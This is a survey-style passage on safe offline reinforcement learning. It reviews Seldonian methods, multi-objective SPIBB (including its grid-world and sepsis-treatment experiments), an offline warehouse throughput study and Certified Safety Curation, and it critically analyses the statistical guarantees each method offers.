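*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to machine learning in general as the Seldonian framework. The user defines the undesirable behaviour and how much risk to tolerate, and the algorithm returns a solution only if the data support it strongly enough. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) explains that improving on an old policy is a special case with a single constraint. The Seldonian Toolkit's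 *Example* on diabetes adjusts the settings of a mealtime insulin calculator, where the harm to avoid is dangerously low blood sugar. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but can't make somebody else's unsafe policy safe. The paper's method tries to do this by rejecting some of the unsafe policy's outputs.

### Exact bounds and the t-test

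The bound in step 3 can come from an inequality that holds for any distribution of costs, such as Hoeffding's, or from an approximation such as Student's t-test, which assumes the average cost is roughly normally distributed. The approximate bounds are much tighter but can fail when accidents are rare.

Suppose the robot's old controller took the direct route across the ice half the time and the detour otherwise. The candidate always takes the direct route, so its true cost of 0.09 is over the budget of 0.06. With 30 test runs, the log has a 21% chance of containing no falls. In that case, the weighted costs and their sample variance are all zero, so the t-test gives an upper limit of zero on the cost and the candidate passes. The failure rate is therefore 21%, higher than the 10% the user asked for.

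Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.35 to the same candidate's estimate, so the test rejects that candidate every time. It also rejects many good policies. For example, a policy that crosses the ice one time in three has a true cost of 0.03, half the budget, but would need about 460 test runs to pass even if its estimated cost were exactly right.

### Requiring that no objective worsens

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, apply both SPIBB, which keeps a new policy close to the baseline where data are scarce, and held-out testing to problems with several objectives. They require that

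Pr( J_k(π) > J_k(π_b) − ζ for every objective k ) > 1 − δ,

where each cost counts as a negative reward. Among the policies that qualify, the aim is to find the one with the highest weighted sum of objectives, using weights that the user chooses.

Their SPIBB version solves a small linear program in each state. The program applies Soft-SPIBB's limit on departures from the baseline and requires that, under the empirical model, the new choice of actions be at least as good on average as the baseline's for every objective. Extra objectives require almost no additional data, since their number appears only inside a logarithm under a square root.

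Soft-SPIBB's bound on the loss then applies to each objective separately. The bound is εV/(1−γ), where ε is the error budget. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is five times the largest possible loss, so evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

Like any guarantee relative to a baseline, the rule can preserve a violation that the baseline already commits. Satija and colleagues also add a remark on fixed cost limits. In terms of cost, their argument gives

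J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_b) + ( Ĵ_c(π) − Ĵ_c(π_b) ) + ξ,

where ξ is the error in the predicted change. The baseline produced the log, so its own cost can be estimated from the recorded runs without importance weights. Suppose that the baseline's cost is at most 0.10, the model predicts a reduction of 0.06, and ξ is 0.01. The new policy's cost is then at most 0.05, which is within the budget of 0.06. If the total exceeds the budget, the method reports that it found no solution. The experiments use only the rule that no objective may worsen.

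### The grid-world results

The first experiment uses 100 random 10×10 grids in which about 30% of cells are pits. The robot earns 1,000 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach it, while a second objective penalises each step in a pit. The baselines mix the best policy with random moves. Satija and colleagues trained on logs of 10, 50, 500 and 2,000 runs with δ = 0.1, and counted a failure whenever the new policy's true performance was worse than the baseline's on either objective.

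| Method | Failure rate as the log grows |
|---|---|
| Maximise the weighted sum in the empirical model | high at every size |
| Add the no-worse rule, but trust the model | high with few runs, then falls |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | below 10% at every size |
| Held-out test with importance weights | below 10% at every size |

More data made the second method safer because its estimates of each action's effect became more accurate. The last two methods already had low failure rates, and larger logs increased their improvement over the baseline. A loose limit of ε = 1 caused more failures than ε = 0.1. The method of Le and colleagues also failed often on these grids, particularly with little data, and no setting the researchers tried solved this.

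With the same amount of data, multi-objective SPIBB with a tuned ε improved more than the held-out test did. But Satija and colleagues tuned ε on a grid where they could measure the true outcome. In a separate test with more kinds of pit, these trends continued for up to 17 objectives. Beyond that, both methods became very conservative, and keeping the baseline was often the best choice.

The held-out test in these experiments is less strict than its stated confidence level implies. The procedure mixes a learned policy with the baseline in ten proportions, tests each mixture, and returns the best one that passes, or the baseline if none does. The test corrects for the number of objectives but not for the ten candidates. It also uses the t-test, an approximation, because the exact bound Satija and colleagues tried was very conservative. They consider extra failures from this approximation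 unlikely in practice. That seems reasonable on these grids, where pits are common, but the icy-grid example suggests that it wouldn't be for rare accidents.

### Treating sepsis from hospital records

The second experiment uses intensive-care records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the policy chooses one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A clustering algorithm sorts the patients' measurements into 750 states. The survival objective is +100 if the patient lives and −100 otherwise, discounted with γ = 0.99. A second objective subtracts 10 for every treatment that occurs fewer than ten times in the training data for that state.

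Satija and colleagues trained on 70% of the patients, tuned on 10% and estimated performance on the remaining 20%. With all the weight on survival, a doubly robust estimator gave these scores:

| Policy | Survival (higher is better) | Rare treatments (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Maximise survival in the empirical model | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Add the no-worse rule, but trust the model | 91.6 | 15.2 |
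| Multi-objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Held-out test | 66.0 | 13.4 |

Only the last two meet the requirement on both objectives. The held-out test probably returned the clinicians' own policy, since its unrounded survival score of 65.95 matches one that Satija and colleagues report for the clinicians on a test set. If so, the apparent gain of about one point comes from a different sample of patients.

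When both objectives had equal weight, every method met the requirement. Multi-objective SPIBB scored 86.8 for survival and 2.5 for rare treatments, but the ε selected in tuning was so large that the scores were the same as with no limit on departures from the baseline.

### What the hospital estimates can and cannot show

The highest survival scores are hard to believe. About 13.8% of the patients died, which would give an average score of 72 without discounting. The clinicians' score of 64.8 is that average discounted over about 11 steps, or 44 hours. If every patient survived after a stay of that length, the score would be about 89. A score of 97.7 would require every patient to survive and finish treatment within about ten hours.

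Even the score of 86.8 would mean that almost nobody died, unless the policy also shortened treatment considerably. Both scores are averages over ten splits of the data with a spread of less than one point, so a small spread doesn't show that an estimate is accurate.

The two estimators in the study also sometimes give different results on safety. For multi-objective SPIBB with ε = 0.1 and all the weight on survival, the doubly robust estimator gives a rare-treatment score of 12.3, better than the clinicians' 13.6, but the weighted version gives 13.8, which breaks the requirement. The researchers set δ to 1 for this method, so the theorem provides no guarantee for any of its hospital policies.

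More patients would reduce the sampling error but not the bias from missing information. Doctors may give vasopressors to patients who look sicker in ways the records don't capture, which would make the drug appear more harmful than it is, however large the log. Sorting patients into 750 states can also hide relevant differences. Satija and colleagues say that their policies are not ready for use in intensive care.

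The records can be used to measure how much each policy departs from normal practice without estimating survival. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressors. The policy optimized only for survival recommended them in 562 of those states, often at high doses, while the multi-objective policy with equal weights recommended them in 93. This comparison is useful for finding recommendations that a doctor should question, but it doesn't show which policy would save more lives.

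### A warehouse trained on growing shares of its log

An Amazon warehouse study, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (Li, Benosman and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a learning curve on real data. It trained policies that set how fast labelling machines release packages onto conveyors. Running the machines too fast congests the conveyors, while running them too slowly makes packages pile up before labelling. The reward combines both problems, so there is no separate cost budget.

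The policies choose new settings every 15 minutes. Li and colleagues trained them on 65,088 records and tested them on 21,510 later ones. Splitting by time matters because neighbouring records overlap, so a random split would put almost the same data in both the training and test sets. The study compares three offline methods, each trained five times.

| Method | Long-term value (fitted Q evaluation) | Immediate reward | Score in a learned simulator |
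|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | +23.0% | −114.2% | 1.00 |
| BCQ | +10.5% | +0.6% | 0.64 |
| TD3+BC | +9.9% | −2.9% | 0.00 |
| Old controller | baseline | baseline | 0.27 |

Li and colleagues then trained on growing shares of the log and evaluated every policy on the same test set. With more data, CQL's estimated long-term value rose and its policy slowed the machines less. The estimates for BCQ and TD3+BC hardly changed. CQL improved consistently when the reward put most of the weight on congestion, but training became less stable when the backlog had a weight of 0.5 or more.

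All of these results are offline estimates, because nobody ran the policies in the warehouse. The CQL curve could rise because the policy improves or because it shifts toward actions whose value the estimator overestimates.

The estimates also conflict. TD3+BC beats the old controller according to fitted Q evaluation but does worse in the learned simulator, whose predictions are off by 22% over eight steps. CQL's immediate reward is much worse than the old controller's on average, and ranges from 17% better to 226% worse across the five training runs. Li and colleagues attribute this to the policies aiming for long-term reward. But with a discount factor of 0.6, one of the values they consider, the first step carries 40% of the total weight, so the later gains would have to be very large to make up for the loss. Settling this would require a cautious trial in the warehouse.

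### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, certify something that is easier to check than a policy, namely the share of unsafe runs in its training set. A run is unsafe if its total cost exceeds the budget. Their method doesn't need a cost for every step:

1. Show a labeller pairs of short clips and ask which is safer. Train a network on the answers to score states.
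2. Score each logged run by the average score of its states.
3. Draw 200 runs at random and ask whether each one went over budget.
4. Use these yes-or-no labels to test the highest-scoring 15% of runs. If they pass, test larger and larger selections, and stop at the first failure.
5. Train a policy to imitate the last selection that passed.

The method has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of runs are unsafe. If no selection passes, it trains on a conservative one and reports that it has no certificate.

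About 30 of the 200 labelled runs fall in the highest-scoring 15%. If a quarter of the runs in that selection were unsafe, a sample of 30 would contain four or fewer unsafe runs just under 10% of the time. The first test therefore passes if at most four of the 30 runs (13%) are unsafe.

Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 tasks from the DSRL benchmark, using its known costs to simulate the labeller:

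| | Policy within budget | Policy over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Training set certified | 4 tasks | 0 tasks |
| Training set not certified | 8 tasks | 3 tasks |

Imitating all the truly safe runs also kept 12 tasks within budget, but that requires a label for every run in the log.

The certificate covers only the training data, so a policy trained on that data can still exceed the cost budget. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, but the policy had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. This selection had no certificate, although it would have qualified for one. Even policies that imitated only safe runs exceeded the budget on three of 20 tasks from two groups of environments. Small imitation errors can take a policy into states that the safe runs never visited.

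A certified selection can still help other learners. CDT, which needs full cost labels, exceeded the budget by almost 50% on two of the four certified tasks when trained on all the data. After training on certified selections, it stayed within budget in all 36 runs across the four tasks.

The 90% confidence level limits how often the method issues a wrong certificate across all possible draws of labels, not the share of issued certificates that are wrong. In repeated draws for the HalfCheetah task, the method issued a certificate 24% of the time, and 20% of those certificates were wrong. For PointGoal2, it issued certificates in only 5% of draws, and all of them were wrong. The failure probability in high-confidence policy improvement has the same limitation, so an approval deserves suspicion when the method rarely issues one.

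### How many labels a stricter limit needs

If a share α of the runs is unsafe, the chance that n random labels show no unsafe run is (1−α)^n. To rule out that share with 90% confidence, this chance has to be at most 0.1. In a large log, the number of labels needed is:

| Unsafe share to rule out | Labels needed within the selection, all safe | Labels needed from the whole log, if the selection is 15% of it |
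|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 60 |
| 10% | 22 | 150 |
| 5% | 45 | 300 |
| 1% | 230 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 15,000 |

Certifying that the unsafe share is below α takes roughly 2.3/α labels if every run in the sample is safe, and more if even one is unsafe. With only 30 labels in the selection, even a perfect record can't rule out an unsafe share of up to 7.4%. Consistent with this, Haroon and Fleming got almost no certificates at a limit of 10% and none at 5%.

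When the selection contains unsafe runs, the number of labels needed for a certificate depends on how far the unsafe share is below the limit. For PointGoal1, the unsafe share of the cleanest selection was 12.7 percentage points below the 25% limit, and 140 labels were enough for a certificate half the time. For CarGoal2, the difference was 3.7 points, and reaching the same success rate took 1,064 labels. Extra labels don't help if no selection has an unsafe share below the limit.

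### What each certificate covers

Haroon and Fleming also certified the finished policies by running each one for 2,000 new episodes and applying a bound that is valid for any distribution of costs between 0 and 1,000. Allowing for rare, very high-cost episodes adds 3.5 to the estimated cost with 2,000 episodes, but would add about 71 with only 100, well over the budget of 20 or 25. They certified that the expected cost was within budget for all five training runs on ten of the 15 tasks. This is the most direct evidence about a policy, but collecting it requires running a policy that may be unsafe.

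| Certificate | What it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence policy improvement | one policy's expected return or cost | known behaviour policy that covers the new one's actions, one test on separate runs |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | each expected return compared with the baseline's | states that can be counted and contain all relevant information, a known or estimated baseline |
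| Certified Safety Curation | share of unsafe runs in the training set | randomly drawn runs with correct labels |
| New episodes with the finished policy | that policy's expected cost | permission to run the policy, a known maximum cost per episode |

The first two certificates also require that the environment stay the same after the log ends and that the recorded states contain everything that influenced both the old controller's choices and the outcomes. The certificate for the training set requires neither condition, because it covers only runs that have already happened.
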